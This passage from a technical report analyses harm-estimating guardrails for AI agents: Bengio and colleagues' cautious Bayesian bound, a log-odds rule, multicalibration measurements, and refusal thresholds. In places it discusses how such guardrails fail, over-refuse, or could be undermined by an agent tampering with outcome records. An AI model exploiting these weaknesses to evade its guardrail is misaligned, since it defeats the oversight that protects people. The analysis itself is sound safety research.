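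The argument also depends on the loss being proper, and developers usually train a language model further on objectives that aren't. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend local optimality to language models. They group a model's possible answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer, and take the probability of the most likely group as the model's confidence. They prove that this confidence is calibrated exactly when no adjustment from a certain family lowers the log loss. For example, a model that is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70% could lower its loss by making every wording of its most likely answer somewhat less likely.

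They then assume that training on log loss leaves no easily learned adjustment of this kind unused. They acknowledge that the theorem about network size only partly supports this assumption. To learn the adjustment, the model must also be able to estimate its confidence before it writes the first word. This is plausible when the question is the capital of France, but not when the problem requires step-by-step reasoning, so the theory doesn't predict calibration on such problems.

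It doesn't predict calibration after reinforcement learning either, and their measurements mostly agree. Suppose one answer has a 70% chance of being right, another has a 30% chance, and the model earns a reward of 1 for a right answer. If it gives the likelier answer with probability v, its expected reward is

0.7v + 0.3(1 − v) = 0.3 + 0.4v,

which is highest at v = 1. The reward therefore pushes the model towards complete confidence, while log loss would have kept v at 0.7. A builder who wants to rely on low loss for a world model's calibration would have to train it on a proper loss to the end, or correct its predictions on fresh labelled data after any other training.

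## The case for a cautious Bayesian bound on harm

Training on a proper loss pushes a predictor towards the true probability, whether its estimate is too high or too low. For a guardrail, though, underestimating harm is worse than overestimating it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several groups of co-authors therefore want a guardrail to consider every theory of the world that the evidence leaves plausible, and to lean towards overestimating harm.

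Their proposal is part of a design called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Scientist AI as a predictor that has no goals of its own, forms theories to explain its data, and answers questions with probabilities. It could give a guardrail the probability that each proposed action would cause harm.

Bengio and colleagues warn that calibration alone doesn't make a predictor trustworthy. Suppose 70% of the texts that discuss a chemical call it safe. A language model that gives "safe" a 70% chance of being the next word is calibrated about what people write, but the chemical may well be dangerous. Scientist AI is supposed to treat the truth of a claim as one possible cause of people making it, and to estimate separately the probability that the claim is true.

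### The highest estimate among plausible theories

Suppose several theories fit the data and one of them is correct, but nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates of harm can give too low a figure if the correct theory predicts more harm than the others, whereas taking the highest estimate can't underestimate the harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts from this idea. However, a large set of theories will usually include one that predicts disaster, so the method needs a rule for dropping implausible theories.

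Each theory i starts with a prior weight P(i), and the weights add up to 1. After the data Z are observed, the theory's posterior weight P(i | Z) is proportional to P(i) times the probability it assigned to Z. The guardrail ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it, where α is a chosen number between 0 and 1. The guardrail's estimate for an action is the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory assigns.

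Let i* be the true theory. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ · P(i*),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never below the true probability of harm, for any action at any time.

The proof shows that the true theory is unlikely ever to lose much weight. When the data come from the true theory, the reciprocal of its posterior weight never rises on average. By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity with this property has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. So the true theory's weight has at most a probability δ of ever falling below δ times its prior. Otherwise its weight stays above α, and because the weights sum to 1, the guardrail always keeps the theory. The highest harm estimate among the theories kept is then at least as high as the true theory's. The proof doesn't require independent observations, so the agent can learn and change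 its behaviour along the way.

Suppose an AI system proposes to delete some old files, and three theories began with equal weight.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance that deleting causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| No program uses the files | 90% | 1% |
| A program uses them, but has a backup | 7% | 4% |
| A program depends on them | 3% | 40% |

With a refusal threshold of 5%, a guardrail that used the weighted average of the three estimates, 2.4%, would allow the deletion. With α = 0.02, the cautious guardrail keeps all three theories, puts the risk at 40% and refuses. With α = 0.05, it drops the third theory and its estimate falls to 4%. With α = 0.1, it also drops the second theory, and the estimate falls to 1%. Each prior weight is one third, so the theorem guarantees a valid bound with probability at least 1 − 3α, or 94%, 85% and 70% for the three settings.

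Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler rule for independent observations from a fixed source. The estimate is the probability of harm under the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. In the example this is the third theory, so the estimate is again 40%. The rule gives a valid bound once the true theory has the most weight. That eventually happens, but the theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed.

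### A simulation with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated agent that chooses among ten slot machines for up to 25 turns. Each machine has ten visible yes/no features, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay. The agent starts with equal weight on all 1,024 possible lists and learns from its winnings. If a single payout exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so pursuing reward conflicts with staying safe. An episode also ends if the guardrail blocks every machine.

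Over 10,000 episodes, the experiment compared the cautious bound with a guardrail that averages over the posterior and with one that uses the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | Almost none at low thresholds, many at 0.1 | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
| Posterior average | None at low thresholds, many at higher ones | Generally lower than with the true probabilities |
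| Cautious bound, α near 0 | Few, even at higher thresholds | Low, because it refuses almost everything |
| Cautious bound, middling α | Similar to the posterior average | Similar to the posterior average |
| Cautious bound, α near 1 | Many | Higher, until early deaths reduce it at a threshold of 0.1 |
| Simpler rule | Similar to the bound with α near 0 | Similar to the bound with α near 0 |

Even with the true probabilities, a threshold of 0.1 doesn't prevent deaths, because a 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

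In this simulation, caution reduced deaths mainly by giving up reward. At intermediate values of α, the cautious bound sometimes led to fewer deaths than the posterior average and sometimes to more, so the results don't show that it offers a better trade-off. The theorem also gives no guarantee at those values, because with 1,024 equally likely lists, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.00005, and no guarantee holds above about 0.001.

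In a separate run without refusals or explosions, the bound for larger α was valid much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true harm probability of 50%, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. The good overall figure came from less dangerous actions. The average over all cases hid the errors that matter most, as an average can also do with calibration.

The setting also favoured the method. The true theory was always among the candidates, and 1,024 theories are few enough for a computer to update every weight exactly.

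### When the true theory is missing or improbable

If the true theory has no prior weight, the guarantee fails, and more data may not help. Bengio and colleagues show this with a fair coin and two candidate theories that are wrong in opposite directions. Suppose heads means harm, and the chance of heads is 70% under one theory and 30% under the other. The posterior swings between the two forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each. With α = 0.02 and equal priors, the guardrail drops the 70% theory whenever there have been at least five more tails than heads. It then estimates the risk at 30% when the true risk is 50%.

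Including many more theories is an obvious remedy, but it shrinks the true theory's prior weight, because the weights must add up to 1, and α has to shrink with it. The Scientist AI papers favour priors that halve a theory's weight for every extra bit in its description. If the true theory takes 100 bits to describe, its prior weight is around 10⁻³⁰, and α must be smaller still.

A guardrail with such a small α would refuse almost anything new. Suppose a theory matches the true one except that it predicts a disaster from some untried action, and this exception takes 20 extra bits to describe. Until somebody tries the action, the two theories fit the data equally well, so the disaster theory keeps about a millionth of the true theory's weight. Once the evidence favours the true theory, a millionth of its weight is still far above α, so the guardrail keeps the disaster theory and refuses the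 action. It does the same for every other untried action that is as easy to describe.

This calculation goes beyond the paper, but Bengio and colleagues recognise that some simple theories may predict harm from harmless actions however much data there is. They leave open how to limit the resulting overcaution. One suggestion is a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. Developers could also choose a larger α, but they would lose the guarantee. The bound seems to work poorly as a general-purpose rule unless the candidate theories are few and well chosen.

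### A guardrail based on the log-odds of harm

A real guardrail can't compute an exact posterior over all theories of the world, so it would have to use a neural network's approximation. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) consider a network Q that estimates the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. Their guardrail uses Q's estimate of the posterior average and relies on conservative thresholds for caution. The 2024 theorem doesn't apply to it because it doesn't search for the most pessimistic plausible theory.

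The designers specify a harmful event H. For each answer that the system might release, Q estimates the probability of H if the system releases the answer and if it abstains. The guardrail then computes

rise = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | abstain), where logit q = ln( q / (1 − q) ).

The guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the risk of harm, compared with abstaining, by at least a chosen limit. This comparison keeps the guardrail from blocking an answer because of harm that would happen anyway.

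Log-odds measure relative changes in probability when harm is rare. If an answer increases the probability of harm from one in a million to two in a million, the log-odds rise by 0.69. If it increases the probability from 50% to 52%, they rise by only 0.08, although the added risk is 20,000 times as large. With a limit of 0.1, the guardrail would withhold the first answer and release the second. The rule also assumes that doing nothing is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where abstaining carries its own risks need separate analysis.

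Small increases in the log-odds of harm can also accumulate. If 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds by 0.01 and the increases add up, the odds of harm become about 22,000 times higher. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit for the whole deployment, and leave open how to divide it among the answers.

### The chance that training yields a dangerous predictor

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm by more than the limit for the whole deployment. The exact posterior, rather than the unknown truth, determines the size of the rise. Their main theorem is

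Pr[ training yields a dangerous predictor ] ≤ F · R.

Randomly initialized networks are sorted into narrow bands by training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band, and F is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. After training, the share of dangerous networks in each band is at most F · R, so the overall share is too. The theorem holds at every stage of training, which matters because training could produce dangerous predictors before it produces a safe one.

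The proof is simple algebra, and the substantive argument is about why F and R should be small. Bengio and colleagues consider only harms that require many coordinated underestimates, and they expect such coordination to be rare among random networks. They also rule out any training signal that depends on the effects of the predictor's answers, so nothing in training directly favours the dangerous networks.

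They illustrate this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users gradually over 100 critical turns each, the guardrail would have to misjudge 10,000 turns as safe. If 1% of networks made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share of dangerous networks would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

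But a network's mistakes on similar questions are usually far from independent. One failure to recognise gradual manipulation could cause all 10,000 misjudgements, and the share would then be closer to 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous networks could be much more common if their errors hardly affect the loss. Underestimates of rare harms are errors of this kind, though the requirement that training give safety questions a minimum weight should help. Multicalibration is designed to find such a shared error, provided the class includes a group that captures it.

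The theorem itself needs only a finite F and a training process that can't reach networks that random initialization could never produce. The wider case for the design rests on many more assumptions:

- Some candidate model of the world gives the true probabilities, and every candidate has positive prior weight.
- The prior is neutral, and nobody has selected the data to steer the predictor.
- The data eventually reveal as much about the true model as observations can, and the causal mechanisms behind future events also operated in the past.
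- The training data distinguish a claim that somebody made from an established fact, and the network interprets statements of fact as intended.
- Only the exact posterior minimizes the training loss, and the network approaches it on the questions it faces in use.
- Safety questions carry a minimum weight in training.
- No part of training rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of its answers.
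- Explicit, audited rules govern every choice made outside the predictor.
- F and R are small.
- A guardrail that used the exact posterior would keep the total rise in harm within the limit.

Nobody can compute F or R directly in practice. Finding many dangerous networks in one band would refute the claim that R is small, but failing to find them wouldn't confirm it. The paper also excludes deliberate misuse, hazards the posterior doesn't capture, and harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

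### How the bound differs from calibration

Neither the 2024 paper nor the 2026 paper adopts a calibration standard for its guarantees. Bengio and colleagues describe an honest predictor as "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic", and they allow developers to use calibration metrics when choosing among outputs. But their formal standard is closeness to the exact posterior, together with a property they call epistemic caution. A predictor violates epistemic caution on a question when, for instance, it gives a probability below 5% and the exact posterior gives one above 10%. The share of such questions must shrink towards zero as training continues. Like calibration, this guarantee concerns an average over questions, so a network with finite training can still be overconfident about a particular action. It also compares the network with the posterior rather than with outcomes.

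The 2024 bound, by contrast, applies to every case, but it only guards against underestimating harm. In the example of 1,000 proposed actions, half have a 35% chance of harm and half have a 5% chance. Suppose the guardrail keeps the true theory and one other, which puts the chance at 20% for every action. It uses the higher probability for each action, so its estimates are 35% for the riskier half and 20% for the rest. At a refusal threshold of 0.25, it blocks only the riskier half, which a guardrail using the calibrated constant predictor can't do. But the cautious estimates aren't calibrated, because only 5% of the actions with an estimate of 20% cause harm. At a threshold of 0.1, the guardrail also refuses those 500 actions, although their true chance of harm is below the threshold.

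A bound can also be valid but useless. A bound that is always 100% never underestimates the probability of harm, just as a predictor that always gives the base rate is perfectly calibrated.

Calibration has the advantage that outcomes can reveal a failure, whereas nobody can check whether the true theory is among the candidates. Outcomes can still provide a partial test of the bound. If the estimate u(x) is never below the true probability, then

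E[ c(x) · (y − u(x)) ] ≤ 0

for every group c. An auditor could test this one-sided form of multiaccuracy on labelled data. If harm is clearly more frequent in some group than the average estimate there, the bound has failed. Neither paper proposes this test, and a bound could pass it while being too low for individual actions.

The bound can sometimes help when an action would corrupt the outcome records, whereas no test on recorded outcomes can. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when somebody records it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, and a small enough α keeps them both with high probability. If tampering with the records is harmful under the theory about actual harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the data would favour the theory about records,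 and the guardrail might drop the other one.

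## Are trained networks already multicalibrated?

Błasiok and colleagues proved that the best network of almost any size is multicalibrated, but developers deploy the network that training finds, which may not be the best one. We have to measure that network to learn whether it still makes systematic errors on identifiable groups. Most measurements so far use small models, and their results seem to conflict. Much of the conflict disappears once we account for how much data each team had and which models it tried to correct.

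### How group size and noise affect the measurement

Any measured multicalibration error contains sampling noise. Suppose a predictor correctly gives every case a 20% chance of a yes outcome. In a group with 100 test cases, the share of yes outcomes will typically differ from 20% by about 4 percentage points, and in a group with 10,000 cases by about 0.4 points. If we report the largest error in any group, that error will often come from one of the smallest groups by chance. Adding more small groups then raises the measured error, even though the predictor hasn't changed.

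Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, therefore divide each group's error by its expected noise. They sort the n cases in a group by prediction and look for the interval of predictions over which the errors add up to the largest total, whatever its sign:

D = (largest value of | Σ (y − p(x)) | over all intervals) / n.

This needs no bins. The noise is the standard deviation that the group's average error would have if every prediction were right:

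σ = √( Σ p(x)(1 − p(x)) ) / n.

Their metric is the largest ratio D/σ over all groups, multiplied by the whole population's σ to put it on the same scale as D. If the predictions are right, D averages at most about 1.6σ in any one group, however small the group is. The largest ratio among hundreds of groups will be somewhat higher by chance. Guy and colleagues report that without dividing by σ, estimates from finite samples are mostly noise.

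The ratio measures how strong the evidence of an error is, not how large the error is. With predictions of 20%, an average error of half a percentage point in a group of a million cases gives a ratio of 12.5, while an average error of 20 points in a group of 25 cases gives only 2.5. A serious error on a rare type of action could therefore go unnoticed, so it is best to report both D and D/σ.

### Small models on tables, images and text

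*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) reports the first broad test. It compares ordinary training with two kinds of post-processing. The first is standard recalibration, which ignores groups. The methods tested included Platt scaling, which adjusts a model's scores with two fitted numbers, and isotonic regression, which uses Pool Adjacent Violators to fit a correction that never reverses the order of the scores. The second is explicit multicalibration, using either Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' original correction algorithm or a newer family of algorithms that treat the problem as a game between two players.

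The experiments included more than 40,000 runs of multicalibration algorithms on over 1,000 separately trained models, using five tabular datasets of about 10,000 to 200,000 rows each. One task was predicting whether a borrower will default. Another 1,700 runs used two image datasets and two text datasets. Each dataset had 10 to 20 overlapping groups. Groups were defined by recorded features and their combinations in the tabular data, by metadata hidden from the model in the image data, and by the presence of certain words in the text data. The main measure was the largest smoothed calibration error in any group, not corrected for noise.

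The results for MEPS, a survey of medical spending with about 11,000 cases, show the general pattern. Each number is the worst-group error, averaged over five splits of the data.

| Model | Ordinary training | Original algorithm | Game-based algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
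| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

The top three models were already well calibrated overall, and no method clearly improved their worst group. The network's apparent gain, from 0.086 to 0.076, is smaller than the variation between splits. Multicalibration did help the bottom three, which started out badly calibrated. On three of the other tables, the gain for the well-calibrated models was at most 0.01. The exception was a set of mortgage applications, where it was 0.03 to 0.05. Hansen and colleagues conclude that on tabular data, models that are calibrated without extra work tend to be multicalibrated too.

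The network's worst-group error of 0.086 is more than three times its overall error of 0.024, so "multicalibrated" here means that the available algorithms couldn't do better. Part of the 0.086 is presumably noise, because a group with 100 test cases would show an error of several hundredths even if the predictions were perfect. The original algorithm ends with a worst-group error of 0.104 and the same accuracy whichever model it starts from, probably because its best setting used all the training data for the correction and left none for the model. If so, that column compares two ways of learning from scratch and is weak evidence about repairing a trained model.

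Post-processing also needs labelled data that the model hasn't seen. A network usually fits its training set so closely that few errors remain there to correct, so the builder has to hold some data back from training. For networks on the mortgage data, the best amount to hold back for the worst group differed from the best amount for accuracy, and improving the worst group lowered accuracy by about 2%. The algorithms were also hard to tune. Across 30 experiments on tabular data, at least 15 different settings of the game-based algorithm came out best. Trying all the settings for one model took one to two hours with 100,000 held-back examples.

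Larger networks gained more from the original multicalibration algorithm, which lowered the worst-group calibration error in five of six experiments on images and text. The error fell from 0.07 to 0.02 for a vision transformer on medical images. It fell from 0.094 to 0.047 for a network that classified Amazon reviews, though accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 84.8%. For DistilBERT, a small language model, the algorithm reduced the error on online comments from 0.060 to 0.043. Isotonic regression, which uses no groups, reduced it to 0.032, so much of that model's worst-group error was ordinary miscalibration.

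The richer networks started with worst-group errors much like those of the well-calibrated models in the table, so their improvement doesn't seem to conflict with the low-loss view. A simpler explanation than their having more left to correct is that the image and text datasets were large enough for the algorithm to learn corrections that held up on new cases.

The largest of these models had 90 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by 2026 standards. Researchers have since tested the ordinary calibration of open language models 800 times as large, and even those are well behind the leading systems.

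### Production models at Meta

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGRAD*, report much larger benefits from an algorithm that Meta uses on hundreds of its production models. MCGrad doesn't need a list of groups. It fits boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) to lower the log loss, using each case's features and the model's current prediction as inputs. It then repeats this with the new predictions. Because a tree can split on both the features and the prediction, it can find the combinations of group and predicted value that matter for multicalibration. MCGrad stops when the validation loss stops falling, and it returns the original model if the first round doesn't help.

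In live tests on 27 production models, all boosted trees that already used Platt scaling, MCGrad did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24. But the tests compared the two methods on the performance metric chosen for each model, and Tax and colleagues don't report the models' multicalibration error. They report squared error for three of the models, where it fell by 0.45%, 1.6% and 7.2%.

For the model with the smallest of these reductions, a measure of how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones rose by a third. MCGrad could produce this gain because it also trains further on the features and so can reorder cases, which Platt scaling can't do. The 24 wins therefore show that the production models had missed useful patterns, but not how much of the benefit came from better calibration on groups.

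On a second platform at Meta, MCGrad lowered log loss for 88.7% of 120 models (median reduction 1.4%) and expected calibration error for 86% (median reduction 54%). The baseline was the unmodified models, so a simpler method might also have achieved part of the improvement in calibration. In a later period, log loss fell for 80.3% of 65 models, with a median reduction of 0.9%. Tax and colleagues examined some of the models that got worse and found mostly engineers' mistakes, such as training and test sets from different populations.

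### Whether the results conflict

Tax and colleagues say their experience contradicts two of Hansen and colleagues' observations: that isotonic regression often does about as well as multicalibration, and that better calibration on groups may reduce predictive performance. Their evidence includes tests on 11 public datasets with up to 3.2 million rows, using logistic regression as the starting model. They measured the largest ratio D/σ on the groups Hansen and colleagues listed and on a much larger collection built from combinations of features. The table gives the average reduction in that ratio.

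| Method | Listed groups | Generated groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 54% | 56% |
| Boosted trees that take a list of groups | 51% | 12% |
| Original correction algorithm | 36% | 1% |
| Isotonic regression | 16% | 10% |

The two methods that work from a list of groups reduced the error on those groups but did little for the rest, as expected, because their guarantee covers only the listed groups. MCGrad did about equally well on listed and unlisted groups. Someone who checks only a dozen listed groups could therefore miss most of the difference between these methods.

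The measured improvement also depends on the amount of data. On MEPS, Tax and colleagues found little evidence of miscalibration, and MCGrad reduced the ratio by only 2.8%. It reduced the ratio by 4% on the credit data, which Hansen and colleagues also used. The two teams therefore agree that there is little to gain on these small datasets. The 93% reduction came from a census dataset with 3.2 million rows. A large dataset lets an algorithm correct smaller errors, but it also makes the ratio larger for an error of the same size. The average starting ratio was 29. With 300,000 test cases and an average p(1 − p) of 0.2, that would correspond to an error of 0.024 across the whole population, or 0.075 in a tenth of it.

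Finally, logistic regression is an easy baseline to beat. MCGrad lowered its log loss by 10.4% on average, probably in large part because boosted trees can represent patterns that a linear model can't. This is consistent with the low-loss view, under which a weak family of models leaves errors behind. Testing that view on these datasets would require applying MCGrad to a carefully trained network or tree model and measuring group errors before and after.

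The two sets of results are therefore mostly compatible. On small datasets, well-trained models have few errors that anyone can find and fix. On large datasets, further training on features and predictions together often uncovers more, even in models that a company relies on. So a builder with plenty of labelled data has good reason to check for these errors, though one with little data may learn nothing from checking.

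### Why corrections have to stop early

Repeated corrections can also make a model worse. In *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) studied algorithms like MCGrad, which feed each round's predictions into the next. They proved that, if each round fits its trees well enough, the smallest multicalibration error reached on the training data in T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

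The researchers started from random forests on five datasets and ran 20 rounds of correction, repeating each experiment with 20 random splits. The error fell smoothly towards zero on the training data, but on held-out data it typically fell at first and then rose, by up to about a third on the smaller datasets. With standard updates, held-out error was lowest within two rounds on the three datasets of at most 2,000 cases, and at around round six on the two with more than 20,000 cases. Tax and colleagues similarly found that MCGrad ran for 20 to 35 rounds on four datasets with between 600,000 and 3.2 million rows.

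A bound that Haimovich and colleagues prove for log loss fits this pattern. It suggests that the number of rounds should grow only with the cube root of the sample size, so doubling the rounds would require eight times as much data. But their experiments used squared error, so the bound doesn't apply to them directly, and five datasets are too few to establish a trend.

Overfitting would be especially dangerous in a predictor of harm if it pushed low predictions too close to zero. If the training cases with the lowest predictions all happened to turn out no, the trees can lower the training loss by moving those predictions towards zero, even if the true probability is higher. MCGrad prevents this by requiring the values of p(1 − p) in each leaf of a tree to add up to at least 20. A leaf then needs 80 cases if the predictions are near 50%, but about 20,000 if they are near one in 1,000. The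 rule protects against false certainty that an action is safe, but it also means MCGrad can't separately correct predictions of a harm that rare in any group with fewer than about 20,000 cases.

### Confidence scores for language models

Early work on language models examined whether a model's confidence tracks the correctness of its answers. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) tested four models with up to 13 billion parameters, which are now mainly of historical interest. They asked each model whether a given answer was true or false and used the relative probability of "True" as its confidence. The groups came from clusters of similar questions or from a language model's annotations.

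They then measured the average squared calibration error within each of 16 topics of MMLU, a standard set of exam questions. After multicalibration, the error fell from 0.178 to 0.019 for ethics and from 0.126 to 0.009 for law. The plain average over the 16 topics fell from 0.091 to 0.023, equivalent to a typical error falling from 30 percentage points to 15. An adjustment similar to Platt scaling, with just two fitted numbers for all questions, brought the average down to 0.027, so about 94% of the improvement came from fixing a general bias in the scores. Multicalibration did better than this adjustment on every topic, but usually only slightly.

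The original type of correction algorithm overfitted and reached only 0.041. Detommaso and colleagues got their better result by correcting larger sets of cases at a time, such as all cases in a group with predictions below some value, and by stopping early. Their experiment doesn't refute the low-loss view, because a model's score for its own answer is a rough heuristic with no calibration guarantee.

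### Semantic calibration before and after instruction tuning

Nakkiran and colleagues tested that view more directly. They estimated a model's confidence by asking it each question 50 times and taking the share of answers with the most common meaning. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often the most common answer is right. Their theory predicts semantic calibration for pretrained models that can predict their confidence before they start to answer.

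Researchers ran more than 650 evaluations of open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Two of the four question sets were about mathematics and two about facts. When pretrained models answered in a word or a sentence, nearly all of them were well calibrated, meaning that their confidence closely matched how often they were right. Calibration did not vary noticeably with size or accuracy, and even models with less than a billion parameters were well calibrated.

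Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The clearest comparison is between three versions of the same seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. The pretrained version and a version fine-tuned on example answers, both trained with log loss, were fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers with an objective that isn't a proper loss, was much worse calibrated. The problem therefore seems to be the training objective rather than instruction tuning itself.

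Step-by-step reasoning also broke calibration on mathematics, even in pretrained models, but it made them underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, even though only a weak plurality of the 50 attempts gave it. The same models were calibrated when they answered the same kind of problem immediately, so the difficulty of mathematics can't explain the failure.

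Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether calibration error arose because the model couldn't predict its own answers in advance. For five Qwen models and three styles of answer, they trained a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, how often the model would reach each final answer. Calibration error was high mainly where the add-on failed, which supports the explanation, although 15 data points can't rule out other causes.

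These findings support the low-loss view for ordinary calibration, but they are much weaker evidence for multicalibration. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that calibration on several datasets at once is multicalibration for the groups that the datasets form. They expect it whenever the model can also recognise which dataset a question comes from. But the four datasets are large groups that are easy to tell apart, and the test would miss errors that cancel within one of them, such as overconfidence about biology and underconfidence about sport. The researchers also expect worse calibration on questions that people often get wrong because of a misconception.

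A guardrail also needs the probability that an action causes harm, which is a different quantity from the probability that an answer is right.

### What would settle the question

None of these studies measures multicalibration on a frontier model. An experiment that did so could work as follows.

1. Collect yes/no questions whose answers became known only after the model's training ended. Read the model's probability of "yes" directly, both before and after instruction tuning.
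2. Choose the groups in advance, including topics, time horizons, features of the wording and their combinations. Also let an algorithm like MCGrad search for further groups, using the model's internal representation of each question.
3. Split the questions into three parts, one for learning corrections, one for deciding when to stop and one for the final test.
4. Using the same data for each, compare Platt scaling, a multicalibration algorithm and further training of the model itself on log loss.
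5. Report D and D/σ for every group, and repeat the test on several models with different losses.

If the low-loss view is right, multicalibration should improve the pretrained model little more than Platt scaling does, and any advantage should shrink as the models' losses fall. If multicalibration helps but further training on log loss helps just as much, the model only needed more ordinary training. A separate correction step is worth having if it improves the model more than both Platt scaling and further training do.

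The experiment would need about 100,000 questions to detect a 5-point error in a group with 1% of the cases, assuming predictions around 20% and a detection threshold of four standard errors. About 1,000 of those questions would fall in the group. Detecting a 2-point error would take 640,000 questions in total. Even then, the test would be of little use for rare harms. In a group of 1,000 actions, a harm with a probability of one in 1,000 would happen about once, which is too few times to distinguish it from a harm that is ten times rarer.

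## What a refusal threshold on harm probability requires

A guardrail uses an estimated probability of harm only to decide whether to allow or block an action, so it can tolerate some errors that would mislead other users of the estimate. But serious harms are rare and refusal thresholds are low, and at low thresholds the usual error tolerances are far too loose. As before, the conditions and examples for guardrails are this report's own, and they apply definitions from papers that don't discuss guardrails.

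### From two costs to a threshold

Suppose that blocking an action costs b in lost work, whether or not the action would have been harmful. Allowing it costs nothing if all goes well and h if it causes harm, with h greater than b. If the chance of harm is p, allowing the action has an expected cost of p·h. The guardrail should block when this is at least b, or in other words when

p ≥ t = b/h.

A refusal threshold of 0.001 therefore amounts to a judgement that one serious harm is as bad as 1,000 refusals.

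Doctors can set treatment thresholds in the same way. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, quote illustrative losses for colorectal cancer of 100 for missing a cancer, 11 for intervening when there is one, and 1 for intervening when there isn't. Intervening reduces the loss by 89 if the patient has cancer and adds 1 if not, so it is worthwhile when the chance of cancer is at least 1 in 90.

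At a low threshold, wrongly allowing an action can be much worse than wrongly blocking one. If the guardrail allows an action whose true risk q is above t, its expected loss compared with blocking is q·h − b = b·(q/t − 1). With t = 0.001, this reaches 999b when q = 1. If the guardrail blocks an action it should have allowed, it loses at most b.

### The condition for a correctly known loss

Decision calibration requires that users can compute their true average loss from the predictions alone. As before, 1( ) equals 1 if the condition in parentheses holds and 0 otherwise. For a guardrail, the two losses are

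predicted loss = b · Pr[ p(x) ≥ t ] + h · E[ p(x) · 1(p(x) < t) ]

true loss = b · Pr[ p(x) ≥ t ] + h · E[ y · 1(p(x) < t) ].

The cost of blocking is the same in both, so the losses are equal exactly when

E[ (y − p(x)) · 1(p(x) < t) ] = 0.

In words, the number of harms caused by allowed actions must match the total predicted for them. This is a single condition, no matter how many different predictions the model makes. It doesn't involve the predictions for blocked actions, which is convenient because nobody observes what those actions would have done. If blocking a harmful action incurred no loss, errors on blocked actions would also count, but only b/h times as much as errors on allowed ones.

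A guardrail that meets the condition does at least as well as one that blocks everything. The allowed actions all have predictions below t, so their average true risk is below t, and the average loss from allowing one is less than b. The condition doesn't guarantee that the guardrail does better than allowing everything, because the blocked actions might all be harmless. Zhao and colleagues' proof of "no regret" also requires tests with other users' decision rules, which for a guardrail means other thresholds.

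Full calibration rules out both failures for the population as a whole, but not for the groups within it. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) gives an example with 50 men, 50 women and a treatment threshold of 50%. A model predicts a risk of 80% for 10 of the men and 40 of the women, and 20% for everyone else. The model is calibrated overall, but the 10 men with a prediction of 80% have a true risk of 40%, and the 10 women with a prediction of 20% have a true risk of 60%. A doctor who follows the model makes the wrong choice for all 20, and would do better to treat every woman and no man.

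### Fixed and adjustable thresholds

A predictor can satisfy the condition at one threshold and fail badly at another. Suppose a guardrail with t = 0.001 screens a million actions. It gives half of them a risk of 0.0001 and the other half 0.0005, but the true risks are 0.0004 and 0.0002. It allows them all, and the predicted and actual numbers of harms are both 300.

Now the operator decides that harm is worse than she had thought, and lowers the threshold to 0.0003. The guardrail blocks the half of the actions with the lower true risk. Its predictions imply 50 harms from the remaining actions, but 200 occur. By the operator's new weighting, the refusals are as bad as another 150 harms, so the total loss is higher than if the guardrail had kept allowing everything.

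To protect an operator who may choose any threshold, we have to impose the condition at every t. Subtracting the condition at s from the condition at a higher threshold t gives

E[ (y − p(x)) · 1(s ≤ p(x) < t) ] = 0.

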